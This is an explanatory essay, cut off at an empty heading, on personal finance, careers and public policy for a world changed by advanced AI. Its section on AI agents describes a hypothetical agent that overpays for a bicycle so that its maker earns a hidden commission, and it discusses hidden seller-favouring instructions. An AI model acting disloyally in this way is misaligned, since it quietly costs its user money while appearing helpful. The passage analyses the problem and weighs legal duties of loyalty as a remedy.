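The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields directly measure real interest rates. On 19 November 2026 it sold ten-year bonds of this kind at a yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, according to the German market report *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). *US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that four days later the real yield was 2.58% for five years, 2.78% for ten and 3.19% for thirty, and that the ten-year yield was about one percentage point higher than a year earlier.

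Chow and colleagues would predict a move in that direction if investors had started to expect AGI. A more ordinary explanation is that American consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate in December. The level isn't remarkable either. With impatience of 1% and θ equal to 1, a real rate of 3.19% corresponds to growth of about 2.2% a year, which is close to normal. In January 2000 the ten-year real yield was 4.41%.

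Andrews and Farboodi examined American bond yields before and after each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. The pattern didn't depend on any one, two or three releases.

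The fall in yields seems to contradict the simple prediction that good news about AI raises interest rates. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, it implies that the average AI release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be an odd reaction to a more capable AI model. The fall would make more sense if investors expected AI profits to go to rich people who save a lot, or to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

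Thirty dates is also a small sample in a market that moves for many other reasons. The ten-year real yield rose by 0.29 percentage points between 6 and 16 November 2026, based on figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). The study is decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it doesn't give savers a reliable way to predict from bond prices when AGI will come.

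Higher real interest rates improve the cautious option. At 2.78%, $10,000 in ten-year inflation-linked bonds becomes about $13,200 in today's prices. The bonds protect their owner from the kind of inflation that hurt Japan's samurai bondholders, provided the government keeps paying and measures prices honestly. But if other people's savings grew tenfold in a boom, the bond owner would be far behind them.

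### How much to risk

People who want to keep up with such a boom have to decide how much to stake on it. The Kelly rule is a formula for choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many favourable bets. For a bet that either pays a profit or loses the whole stake, it is

share of wealth to stake = p − (1 − p) ÷ b

where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked. Suppose an investment in a start-up has an even chance of tripling in value or becoming worthless. Then p is 0.5, b is 2, and the rule says to stake 25%.

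The table shows what happens to someone who starts with $10,000 and makes ten such investments in a row. The typical result is the median, which comes from five wins and five losses.

| Share staked each time | After a win, wealth is multiplied by | After a loss | Typical result | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Kelly) | 1.5 | 0.75 | $18,000 | $32,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $93,000 |
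| 75% | 2.5 | 0.25 | $950 | $242,000 |
| 100% | 3 | 0 | $0 | $577,000 |

Larger stakes raise the average outcome but ruin the typical investor. If investors bet everything each time, one in 1,024 wins all ten bets and ends up with about $590 million, and the rest end up with nothing.

Trammell and Patel point out that the Kelly rule is the best way to invest only in the sense that it maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. A cautious person may want to stake less. But if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, people who roughly follow the rule will eventually own nearly everything, because the others will have gone bust by risking too much or fallen behind by risking too little.

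For someone who starts with little, that isn't fast enough. A person with $10,000 who bets the Kelly stake would typically need about 117 of these bets to reach $10 million. A person who stakes everything each time could get there with seven wins in a row, but the chance of that is one in 128. Trammell and Patel therefore tell people who want a noticeable share of the future to invest with an unusually high tolerance for risk, and admit that "you will probably go bust". Those who do become very rich should then save almost everything and take much less risk.

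This advice is meant for people who care about their place in the distribution, not about how much they will have to live on, and it makes sense only for that goal. The woman with $10,000 to spare, however, needs her savings mainly to support her if she has no wage, so losing them would hurt most in the outcome she is saving for. The points in her example follow the same logarithmic rule, so even if she needed none of her wealth for daily expenses, she would never want to stake more than Kelly's 25%.

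Nobody knows the odds for AI investments, and misjudging them is expensive. If the chance of tripling the money is really 40%, the right stake is 10% of an investor's wealth, and one who keeps staking 25% will typically lose about 1% of her wealth with each bet. If the chance is one in three, the right stake is zero.

### Getting a stake in AI companies

Todd's advice to invest in companies that would gain from AI is hard to follow if those companies don't sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel gave the example of xAI, the maker of the Grok models, which the sultan of Oman could invest in directly but an American with an ordinary retirement account could not. xAI's business now belongs to SpaceX, whose shares anyone has been able to buy since 12 June 2026. But the price the first public buyers paid already made Musk a trillionaire, so the early gains had gone to earlier investors.

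Small investors can also own part of a private company indirectly, as Microsoft's shareholders own part of OpenAI, but this dilutes the gain. If a private stake makes up a tenth of a listed company's value and grows tenfold, while the rest of the company stays the same, the listed company's shares rise by only 90%.

Investing in one AI company is much riskier than investing across the industry. Suppose there are ten AI companies of equal value, one of which will become worth 30 times as much while the other nine fail, and no one can tell which will succeed. An investor who buys shares in only one has a 90% chance of losing everything. If she divides her money equally among all ten, she triples it. But if three of the ten are private and she can't buy their shares, she has a 30% chance of losing everything even if she invests in all the other seven.

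Whether AI shares reduce a person's financial risk also depends on their job. A translator who could lose work to AI might buy them as a kind of insurance, since they might rise just when her income falls. This insurance isn't reliable, because competition between AI companies might push the price of translation so low that customers get all the benefit and shareholders get none. An engineer at an AI company who keeps his savings in its shares adds to his risk, because he could lose his salary and his savings at the same time.

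The blogger Brewer points to the railways as a precedent. Investors overbuilt them in Britain in the 1840s and in the United States in the 1880s. The tracks stayed useful and new owners often ran them successfully, but the original investors lost a lot of money. AI could likewise change the world and still be a bad investment for people who bought when prices were highest.

Mowshowitz also has a moral objection to investing in AI companies that need funding, because he thinks the money speeds up a technology that may kill everyone. He is less concerned about shares in Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which have so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they can spend. For readers who share his fears, the investment that would protect them financially could also make the danger worse.

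### Borrowing to bet on AI

Debt increases all of these risks. Suppose someone has $50,000, borrows another $50,000 from her broker and buys $100,000 of AI shares. If the shares double, she has $150,000 after repaying the loan, compared with $100,000 if she hadn't borrowed. If they halve, she loses all her own money. The broker will usually sell her shares before then to protect the loan, so she gains nothing even if they rise tenfold the following year.

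A fixed-rate mortgage is safer, because the lender can't demand the money back when share prices fall. Suppose a man borrows $100,000 against his house at 6% to buy shares. If AI disappoints, the shares might be worth $30,000 while he owes about $600 a month for 30 years, but he would probably still have his job and could pay. He is worse off if he loses his job to AI before his shares have risen, because he then has to sell them cheaply to make the payments or risk losing the house.

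Mowshowitz advises against large debts for anything except a home. He argues that people who borrow now and mean to repay in 2033 if the world is still there have to start preparing now, so the loan doesn't give them much more to spend. Others may hope to profit because market prices will reflect AGI before the debt falls due. He calls that putting one's financial future "on quicksand", because they need to be right about the timing as well as the technology.

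Todd and Mowshowitz disagree less about mortgages. Both see some advantage in a long fixed-rate loan, and Mowshowitz adds that American mortgages get favourable tax treatment. But he says only "maybe" to buying a house, because it ties up money and makes moving harder.

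## What can a person do besides managing money?

In *Personal AI Planning*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman writes that he is raising his children for the world of the recent past, although he expects a different one. He reasons that if AI becomes extremely capable, people will probably end up either rich or dead, and his choices at home will hardly affect which. Those choices matter most if AI turns out to be about as important as the internet.

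His argument leaves out the futures in between, such as ten years of falling wages, an epidemic someone designed with AI, or a boom that benefits only one country's citizens. Most non-financial advice is useful mainly in futures like these. It also has to be worth following if AI progress stalls, which nobody can rule out.

### Choosing work

A machine that takes over part of a job can make the person who does the rest more valuable. Todd told Qureshi (2026) that AI has been good at recognising images for years, yet the number of American radiologists has grown and they earn about $500,000 a year. They spend only about a third of their time analysing images. If software halves that time, they can finish a day's work in five-sixths of a day, so each radiologist gets 20% more done. Hospitals may then hire more radiologists, because each one brings in more money.

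Bank tellers had a similar boom until 2008. Cash machines cut the average American branch from 21 tellers to 13, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the total number of tellers rose. The boom ended when customers moved to online banking. In 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, Todd concludes that people should choose skills rather than job titles. The best skills are hard for AI, help others put AI to use, produce something people would buy much more of if it were cheaper, and take a long time to learn. Preparing tax returns doesn't meet the third condition, because people need only one a year. Waiting tables at a good restaurant may be hard to automate, but many people can learn it, so Todd expects its pay to grow only as fast as the economy. He is most optimistic about managing people and AI systems, deciding what an organisation should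 do, and skilled physical work such as wiring data centres.

Automation's effect on workers also depends on which of their tasks it takes over. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that accounting software took over bookkeepers' simple tasks. The remaining work was more specialised, so fewer people did it and their pay rose. Inventory systems took over warehouse workers' hard tasks, so more people could do the job and pay fell.

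Long, messy projects protect people less than they did. When Todd gave his advice in June 2025, AI could do software tasks about an hour long, and by February 2026 the time horizon METR measures was 12 hours. Other protections depend less on what AI can do.

| Protection | Why a person stays in the job | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or legal liability | Someone has to answer in court for a bridge that falls down | A new law, or one engineer signing off the work of fifty machines |
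| Professional lobby | Doctors and lawyers influence the rules on who may compete with them | Voters who see that AI is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes |
| Physical presence | Robots are scarce, and developers lack data to train them | Mass production of capable robots |
| Preference for humans | Customers are paying for the person | A machine so much cheaper or better that they stop |
| Slow organisations | Managers take years to change procedures | AI workers that fit into the existing procedures |

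Some manual workers could keep their jobs for years because replacing them would require building so many robots. 80,000 Hours estimates that automating all manual jobs would take about a billion robots, and that factories so far make millions. If factories made 5 million in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass a billion in the eighth. That would give a 58-year-old electrician time to retire, but not an 18-year-old apprentice. Drivers probably have less time than electricians, because robots are likely to handle warehouses and roads long before they can wire an old house.

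The preference for humans could last longest, because better technology doesn't necessarily remove it. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas for each café. According to Imas, education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But part of the demand seems to be for status. In an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people offered about twice as much for a product once they knew that randomly chosen others couldn't have it. *Human or Robot?* (2025) cites a study in which customers of luxury services were less keen on robots than other customers, because they wanted to feel superior to whoever served them. Jobs like these might survive in a very unequal economy, but not everyone would want one.

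People who prefer human work can also be swayed by price. Most couples play a recording at their wedding, though most would like live musicians. If millions of former office workers looked for jobs in care and hospitality, pay there could fall even while demand grew. Imas is more worried about developing countries, which have depended on making goods for rich countries.

Todd is wary of training that takes many years, such as medicine or a doctorate, though he thinks finishing a degree is still worthwhile for most people. A student who starts medical school now may not finish specialising until the late 2030s, and could then face either a crash in wages or continued growth. In a model by Epoch AI, wages rise about tenfold and then crash at around that time, but they keep rising if people stay necessary for just 1% of tasks.

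Todd also advises against giving up a well-paid office career to become a plumber. Suppose a consultant earns $100,000 and a plumber $60,000. If the consultant's pay falls by 5% a year and the plumber's rises by 3%, the plumber will earn more after just over six years. If AI progress stalls, a consultant who retrained will have given up $40,000 a year for nothing. A sudden collapse in consulting would make retraining the better choice, so Todd suggests moving towards the parts of office work that need social skills or management.

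Nobody has studied whether this advice helped the people who followed it, and career advice about technology goes out of date quickly. About ten years ago, 80,000 Hours told people to learn to code, just before demand for coders grew rapidly. Mowshowitz gave the same advice in 2023. By 2025, Todd thought that spending a month or two learning to code might be worth more than before, but that spending several years on it might be worth less. Someone who spends months rather than years learning a skill loses less time if the forecast is wrong.

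### Where to live

Todd recommends citizenship of a country that is likely to control AI wealth, such as the United States or a close ally. A government that taxes AI companies will probably pay its own citizens first, as Kuwait shared its oil money with citizens and not with foreign workers. Citizenship helps only if the government still makes such payments, and it helps most if little money crosses borders.

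A move abroad has to begin early because securing the right to stay can take years. An engineer on an American H-1B work visa usually has 60 days to find another employer if she loses her job, so if AI replaces her, she could lose both her salary and her right to stay. A permanent resident normally has to wait five years before applying for citizenship. If AI progress stalls, she may still have gained from higher pay, but she will have spent those years far from her parents, and as an American citizen she will have to file US tax returns wherever she lives.

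The case for moving rests on guesses about which country will hold the wealth and whether its government will share it. Citizens of an allied country would depend on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as their own. A country at the centre of an AI race is also a more likely target in a war. Todd suggests living outside the big cities, which might be safer in a war or an epidemic but could be further from a hospital and from the rich customers who would pay for service from a person.

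### Staying alive and healthy

If AI speeds up medical research, people who survive the next few decades might live much longer than they now expect. This makes it more important to avoid deadly risks now. Suppose a man of 35 expects to live another 45 years, but thinks there is a 20% chance that new medicine will let him live another 165. On average, he has 69 years ahead of him. A one-in-1,000 risk of death now then shortens his expected life by 25 days, compared with 16 days without the new medicine.

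Nobody has yet shown that AI can extend human life in this way, but most of the resulting advice is good anyway. Per mile, American motorcyclists die more than 20 times as often as people in cars. Giving up a motorcycle means losing some fun, and seeing a doctor about high blood pressure requires almost no sacrifice, though neither would help in an AI takeover that kills everyone.

Postponing something because medicine is expected to improve is riskier. A 38-year-old woman who waits for better fertility treatment may lose her chance to have children if it doesn't arrive. Mowshowitz tells people who want children to have them, even if they fear that AI will end the world, because he would rather exist for a while than never exist.

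### Supplies and neighbours

A household can prepare for an epidemic or a cyberattack on the power grid, both of which AI could make more likely. On 28 April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity for hours. Trains stopped, and many people couldn't use their phones or pay by card. In that blackout, which AI didn't cause, a family with water, tinned food, a battery radio and some cash was much better off. A month earlier, the European Commission had urged households to keep supplies for 72 hours. Supplies for two weeks cost perhaps a few hundred dollars, and the family can eat the food if nothing happens. Hackers who get into online storage can't reach copies of photographs and documents on a disconnected drive.

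These supplies are meant for a temporary disruption and won't support a family through ten years without wages. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* recommends writing down a plan now and deciding later whether to carry it out, and warns against cashing out all one's savings because of a forecast.

Friends and relatives can help with more kinds of trouble than stored supplies can. They can lend money, look after children and pass on news of jobs, and a grandmother who gets a call asking for money in her grandson's cloned voice can ring him to check. Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues combined 148 studies in 2010 and found that people with stronger social ties had about 50% higher odds of surviving the study period. Illness can also cause isolation, so the ties may not explain the whole difference. Most people enjoy their friends, so they would lose little by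 keeping up these ties even if AI progress stalled.

Mutual help works best when people don't all need it at once. Five friends who are all translators may lose their incomes in the same year, but a translator whose sister is a nurse and whose neighbour grows vegetables has more to fall back on.

### Keeping one's own judgement

People can lose skills they stop practising, sometimes without noticing. In a study of nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of the students a chatbot for maths practice. Those students solved more exercises than the others, but scored 17% lower on a later test without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. At four centres in Poland, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it, and in 22% afterwards. Other changes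 at the centres could explain part of that drop.

The Turkish result suggests working out an answer before asking the AI system for the strongest objection to it. Someone who drafts a letter to her brother before asking for comments is also more likely to send one she means. Sending words they didn't mean was a problem for some users in the study of Claude conversations. This habit takes time, and an employer who pays by output may not allow it, but it preserves a skill that will still be useful if AI stalls.

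Other people can distort a person's judgement as easily as software can. Mowshowitz recalls an earlier episode in which, by one account, dozens of people acted on extreme beliefs. He thinks they mostly picked up these beliefs from one another. One of them, Cate Hall, now admits the beliefs made little physical sense. Mowshowitz expects AI to be very dangerous, but tells readers not to adopt his estimate of the danger, or their friends', before making a major decision.

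### An AI agent that works for its user

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for someone, such as booking a flight or negotiating a phone contract. Suppose a man tells his agent to buy a certain bicycle for at most $500. One shop sells it for $430, but the agent buys it for $470 from another shop, which pays the agent's maker a $20 commission. The man may be delighted, because the price was below his limit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses a similar case to explain that an agent can be helpful without being loyal.

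According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law already requires human agents, such as brokers, to act "loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the agency relationship". The principal is the person the agent acts for. Agents may not use gaps in their instructions to benefit themselves or a third party without the principal's consent, so a $500 limit doesn't allow an agent to spend $470 when $430 would do.

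A company can break this standard with hidden instructions, for instance to favour certain sellers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes training agents to put the user first except where that would break the law. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that the duties of a broker or guardian don't currently extend to conversational AI, and proposes that an agent would have to disclose conflicts of interest and could decline to answer where a conflict would seriously harm the user. It also couldn't sell or use the user's information in ways that hurt him. Disclosure is the weakest of these duties, because the cyclist would learn about the $20 but would still have to find the $430 bicycle himself.

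Companies that sell AI agents have a strong motive to be disloyal to their users. In the survey behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people would pay the most for an agent that supported them at work, but the median was only $8.99 a month. A single $20 commission is worth more than two months of those payments. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, so a company could profit from seeming loyal whether or not it was.

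*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) calls agents under a platform's control "double agents" and argues that independent developers should build alternatives. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) goes further and proposes an agent that the user owns and controls, using data from the user's own devices. Ownership would remove the commission. But few users could tell whether the model's developer had trained it to prefer certain brands, and a model that runs at home will usually be weaker than one in a data centre.

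An AI agent that is loyal to its user is useful while people still have money to spend and courts enforce contracts. It can't replace lost wages, and it may negotiate badly against a landlord whose agent has a hundred times the compute. If AI progress stalls, it can still help with ordinary purchases, such as finding a cheaper bicycle.

### Could people enhance themselves to keep pace?

Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink in 2016, has promoted the company's brain implants partly as a way for people to keep up with AI. He argues that people already rely on computers but exchange information with them very slowly, through their thumbs and eyes, and that a direct connection would remove this bottleneck.

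Existing brain implants are for people with severe disabilities. By early 2026 about twenty people had received Neuralink's device, which lets a paralysed person move a cursor by thinking. In 2023 research groups at Stanford and in San Francisco turned two paralysed women's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160. A healthy person gains nothing from an implant slower than talking, and brain surgery carries a risk of infection and bleeding.

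A faster connection to computers than typing may not help people much, because the bottleneck may be the brain rather than the thumbs. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people process only about 10 bits a second, in activities from typing to solving Rubik's cubes. Future implants might do some of the thinking, but an employer could then buy that technology without hiring the person.

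Restrepo's wage ceiling shows how briefly the advantage could last. Suppose an implant doubles what an engineer can do in an hour, so that AI would need twice as much compute to replace her. Her maximum wage rises from $40 to $80. If the price of compute halves every year, her maximum wage falls back to $40 after one year and to $5 after four. Something similar happened in chess. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Programs have since become so strong that the person adds very little.

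Mind uploading would copy a brain into software, like the ems in Robin Hanson's scenario. Its advocates hope that uploaded people could think faster on faster hardware and make copies of themselves, as AI systems can. In 2024 scientists published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. Uploading a mind would also take more than a wiring diagram. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986 and still can't reproduce all of its behaviour from the map.

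Even perfect uploading might not protect anyone's income. Copies would compete with one another for work, as Hanson's ems do, and an AI system that doesn't have to imitate a human brain might do the same work more cheaply. An upload would also run on a computer that someone could switch off. If the scan left the original person alive, she would still need an income and would face competition from her own upload.

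### What if everyone did the same?

Some measures protect a person only by moving her ahead of others. Suppose an insurance company employs 100 clerks, and AI leaves work for 20. A clerk who learns to direct the AI systems before her colleagues will probably stay. If all 100 spend their evenings learning, 80 still lose their jobs. The training helps the group only if it makes insurance so much cheaper or better that customers buy more. If they bought three times as much, 60 clerks could stay, though under full automation the company would need none of them.

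The Algorithmic Bridge makes the same distinction about supplies: most of its plan would benefit everyone if everyone followed it, but buying all the toilet paper in the nearest supermarket would not. The same purchase can fall into either category, depending on when people make it.

| Measure | If one person does it | If everyone does it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to direct AI before one's colleagues | She keeps her job | More people keep theirs only if demand grows |
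| Buying water during an emergency | She has enough | The shelves are empty, and others go without |
| Buying water a year earlier | She has enough | Shops restock, and everyone has enough |
| Avoiding dangerous activities | She probably lives longer | People in general live longer |
| Using a loyal AI agent | She avoids hidden commissions | Sellers gain nothing by paying them |
| Using a stronger negotiating agent than the other side | She pays less rent | The advantage mostly cancels out |

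The measures that everyone could take at once mostly protect health, safety and judgement. They do little for the income of people whose work has lost its value. To protect income, the guides rely heavily on acting early, having scarce skills and holding the right passport, which can't protect a whole population.

Citizenship is the clearest example of the limit. If the American government paid out $1 trillion a year from AI profits, about 340 million people would get roughly $2,900 each. If another 340 million people moved there and qualified, everyone would get half as much, unless the newcomers added to the profits. Voters would probably close the border long before that. The same $1 trillion divided among the world's 8.2 billion people would be about $120 each.

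## How could income and ownership be shared?

A government that wanted everyone to gain from AI could send people money, own part of the AI companies on their behalf, give each person shares, or give each person computing power. Any of these might be worth $1,000 a year to a retired bus driver at first. If a later government reversed the policy, how much he kept would depend on what he legally held.

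| Measure | Who pays | What the recipient holds | How a later government could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfer | Taxpayers, every year | A right under an ordinary law | Change the law |
| Public wealth fund | Whoever supplies the first shares or money | Usually only a right to payments, with no share to sell | Spend the income on something else, or sell the fund |
| Individual capital account | The government, and often parents or employers | Shares in the recipient's own name | Stop new deposits, or tax the balance |
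| Grant of compute | The government or AI companies | Permission to use someone else's machines | Change the terms or cut off access |

Cash payments are the easiest form of sharing to start and to stop. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled that a right to future benefits from Social Security, the federal pension system, isn't property in the way that a house is, although many Americans think they have bought those benefits with their contributions. The ruling allowed the government to stop the pension of Ephram Nestor, who had paid in for 19 years before it deported him for having once been a Communist.

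Alaska's oil fund has stronger protection, but only for its capital. A 1976 constitutional amendment allows legislators to invest that capital but not spend it. The yearly dividend to residents has no such protection. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a state budget deficit, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later. The fund now has over $89 billion, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate bill of June 2026. That is about $120,000 for each resident, and 5% of that would be $6,000. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, mainly because legislators use most of the fund's income to pay for state government.

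Individual accounts have survived a change of government better. Britain's Child Trust Fund gave children born from September 2002 an account with at least £250 from the state. A new government stopped the payments, so babies born after the first days of 2011 got nothing, but older children kept their accounts.

### What politicians and AI companies proposed in 2026

Bernie Sanders's Senate bill, introduced on 18 June 2026, is the most detailed proposal. Every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would make a one-time transfer of 50% of its shares to a fund in the US Treasury. A company that also ran an online shop would have to split off its AI business within 90 days, and the public would get half of only that business. Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares. The President would nominate them from a list from Congress, and no more than four could belong to the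 same party. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, a company that didn't hand over its shares would still owe them, plus a penalty of $1 million.

Citizens would own nothing directly. The fund would pay 5% of its value to the Treasury each year for direct payments and for things like health care and housing. A later Congress could change the split. According to the bill's summary, if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. This is misleading, because a fund that owned half the shares would bear half the loss.

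BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that the bill, S.4825, has been in committee since the day Sanders introduced it. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. Some Republicans like the general idea. Vice President Vance said that President Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, but prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Trump had already called for a national wealth fund in a February 2025 executive order that didn't mention AI.

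Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them and can prosecute them, so it couldn't stay neutral if it also owned them. If the Treasury received billions from a company each year, the government would have a reason to let that company release a risky product. Sanders instead expects commissioners to use their votes to slow AI down. Either could happen, depending on whom the President nominates. DeHaven also points out that Norway and Alaska filled their funds with revenue from resources they already owned or controlled. Sanders replies in effect that the public has a claim on AI too, because companies trained it on the writing and art of tens of millions of people.

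OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" two months before Sanders proposed his fund. It would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay the returns directly to citizens, according to a passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The passage leaves open who would supply the money. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

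Gardels reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that large companies give a public fund 2.5% of their market value in shares each year. If the fund sold nothing, the public would own half of each company after about 27 years. Prospect, a British magazine, reports that Altman has also proposed giving 5% of OpenAI to a national fund, and suggests that the state might be accepting a share of wildly overpriced businesses. A 5% stake in the companies covered by Sanders's bill would pay a tenth of what his fund would.

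Anthropic proposes different responses for unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level, according to Fortune. The rate was 4.3% at the time. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that Anthropic wants capital accounts now, along with wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. More generous unemployment benefits would follow in a recession, and something like a basic income only if unemployment became unprecedented. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it is less certain what would be right in that last case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

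The unemployment rate could be a poor trigger for sharing income. A former translator who now earns $2 an hour counts as employed, and one who has given up looking for work doesn't count as unemployed. In the economic models of full automation, wages collapse even though everyone who wants a job has one.

Sanders's summary cites Anthropic as a supporter of wealth funds with stakes in AI, but the page it links to is a collection of policy ideas that Anthropic says don't necessarily represent its own positions.

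### What would a $7 trillion fund pay?

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion. A 5% payout would be $350 billion in the first year, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans if the Treasury used all of it for direct payments. To pay everyone $25,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need $170 trillion.

A fund can't keep paying out more than it earns. If its shares returned 3% a year after inflation, paying out 5% would shrink it by about 2% a year. After full automation, returns might be much higher, but the economy would be growing fast too. The table assumes the fund earns 20% a year while the economy grows by 18%, and prices and the population stay the same.

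| Paid out each year | First payment per person | Payment after 30 years | Fund's size relative to the economy after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $410 | $59,000 | Unchanged |
| 5% | $1,030 | $68,000 | 46% of what it was |
| 10% | $2,060 | $36,000 | 12% of what it was |

Citizens would have to choose how much of the fund to spend and how much to keep invested. A high payout would help people who have just lost their wages, but it would leave the public owning a shrinking share of the economy. Even the 10% payout would not be enough to live on in the first year, so people would need cash transfers from another source until the fund had grown.

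Sanders's fund would also pay only Americans. The same $350 billion divided among everyone in the world would be about $43 each. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system and for planning it now, since no existing institution could pay people worldwide.

### Accounts and compute

A US law passed in July 2025 created investment accounts for children, called "Trump accounts". The Treasury puts $1,000 into the account of each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents open one. Since 4 July 2026, families have been able to add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that hold American shares, and the child generally can't withdraw it before the year she turns 18.

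At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 in a child's account grows to about $3,400 in 18 years. If her parents also add $5,000 every year, she has about $173,000, or 51 times as much. Accounts can therefore give every child some capital and still preserve most of the existing inequality. If a boom raised the return to 20% a year, the $1,000 alone would grow to almost $27,000, which would help a child whose account started before the boom. A later Congress could decide not to open accounts for children born after it.

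An adult without wages might also spend the whole balance in a year. Trammell and Patel suggest that, without other redistribution, governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, because those who ran out could never build it up again. A limit would protect owners from their own mistakes, but it could also stop them from paying for an operation they badly need.

People could receive a share of the computing power that AI runs on. In May 2024 Altman wondered on a podcast whether everyone might get some of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. OpenAI's 2026 paper takes a weaker position. The Decoder reports that it treats access to AI as basic to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. A chatbot is useful to a shopkeeper, but access to it doesn't give her an income once her customers can use it too.

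The value of a compute grant depends heavily on how the law defines it. Suppose everyone gets 1,000 hours a year on a certain chip, and each hour sells for $2, so the grant is worth $2,000 a year. If the price halves every year, the grant is worth only $250 a year after three years. A fixed fraction of a country's total compute would hold its value much better, because the total would grow as the price fell. The citizen's dividend in *AI 2040*, which governments tie to compute production, would have a similar advantage.

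A grant of compute works much like cash if people can freely sell it. If they can't, it benefits only those who have a use for it. Either way, holders depend on the data centre's operator, who could cut them off without going to court first.

### Taxing capital

Transfers require tax revenue, and governments would be losing the wages they now tax. If machines took over all work and output stayed the same, the American government would have to collect and pay out about 60% of national income to replace everyone's wages. If output doubled, 30% would be enough.

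Trammell and Patel recommend a high tax on capital, with rates that rise with wealth, because large fortunes would otherwise compound and make inequality extreme. They accept that it would be costly. When growth comes from building more machines, a tax that reduces investment also reduces growth. Suppose machines earn 20% a year and their owners reinvest 90% of it, so the economy grows by 18%. If the government takes a quarter of the income and gives it to people who spend it all, growth falls to 13.5%. After 30 years the economy is 45 times its original size instead of 143 times. Most people would still prefer the smaller economy if the larger one left them with no income.

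A flat tax on consumption, which the government pays back in equal amounts to everyone, would give people no reason to save less, because it takes the same share of their spending this year or in ten years. But a rich family that spent little would go on accumulating companies and the influence that comes with them. If the tax had higher rates for the rich, they could also put off their spending until a friendlier government lowered the rates.

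Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, because people care somewhat less about their heirs' money than about their own, and would have spent roughly half of what they leave if they had lived as long as they planned for. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and top up small ones, perhaps with a payment for every baby. If medicine extended lives by a century, though, the government would collect the revenue a century later.

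### Why one country can't easily do it alone

A rich family can live in France and invest in factories in Singapore. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments tax income from capital at lower rates than wages, and they expect full automation to make the problem worse.

Suppose an investor has $1 million of machinery in each of two countries, and the first raises its taxes. She can't move the machinery, but she can put all her new investment in the second country. At a return of 5%, it takes more than eight years before she has twice as much there as in the first. At 100%, it takes less than one. The shift would be even faster if machines wore out or became obsolete sooner. Factories without workers could also be built where few people live or where people have little education, and eventually perhaps on the open ocean or in space, where no government has jurisdiction.

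Countries could agree on a minimum tax and punish those that undercut it. This is feasible today because most tax havens have few people and therefore small economies, so larger countries can sanction them at little cost. After full automation, a haven that attracted enough machines might outgrow all other countries combined and be in a position to threaten them. An agreement would be much easier to make before that happened. Trammell and Patel call it a "tenuous hope" that AI could help countries detect cheating and commit themselves to punishing it.

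### Natural resources

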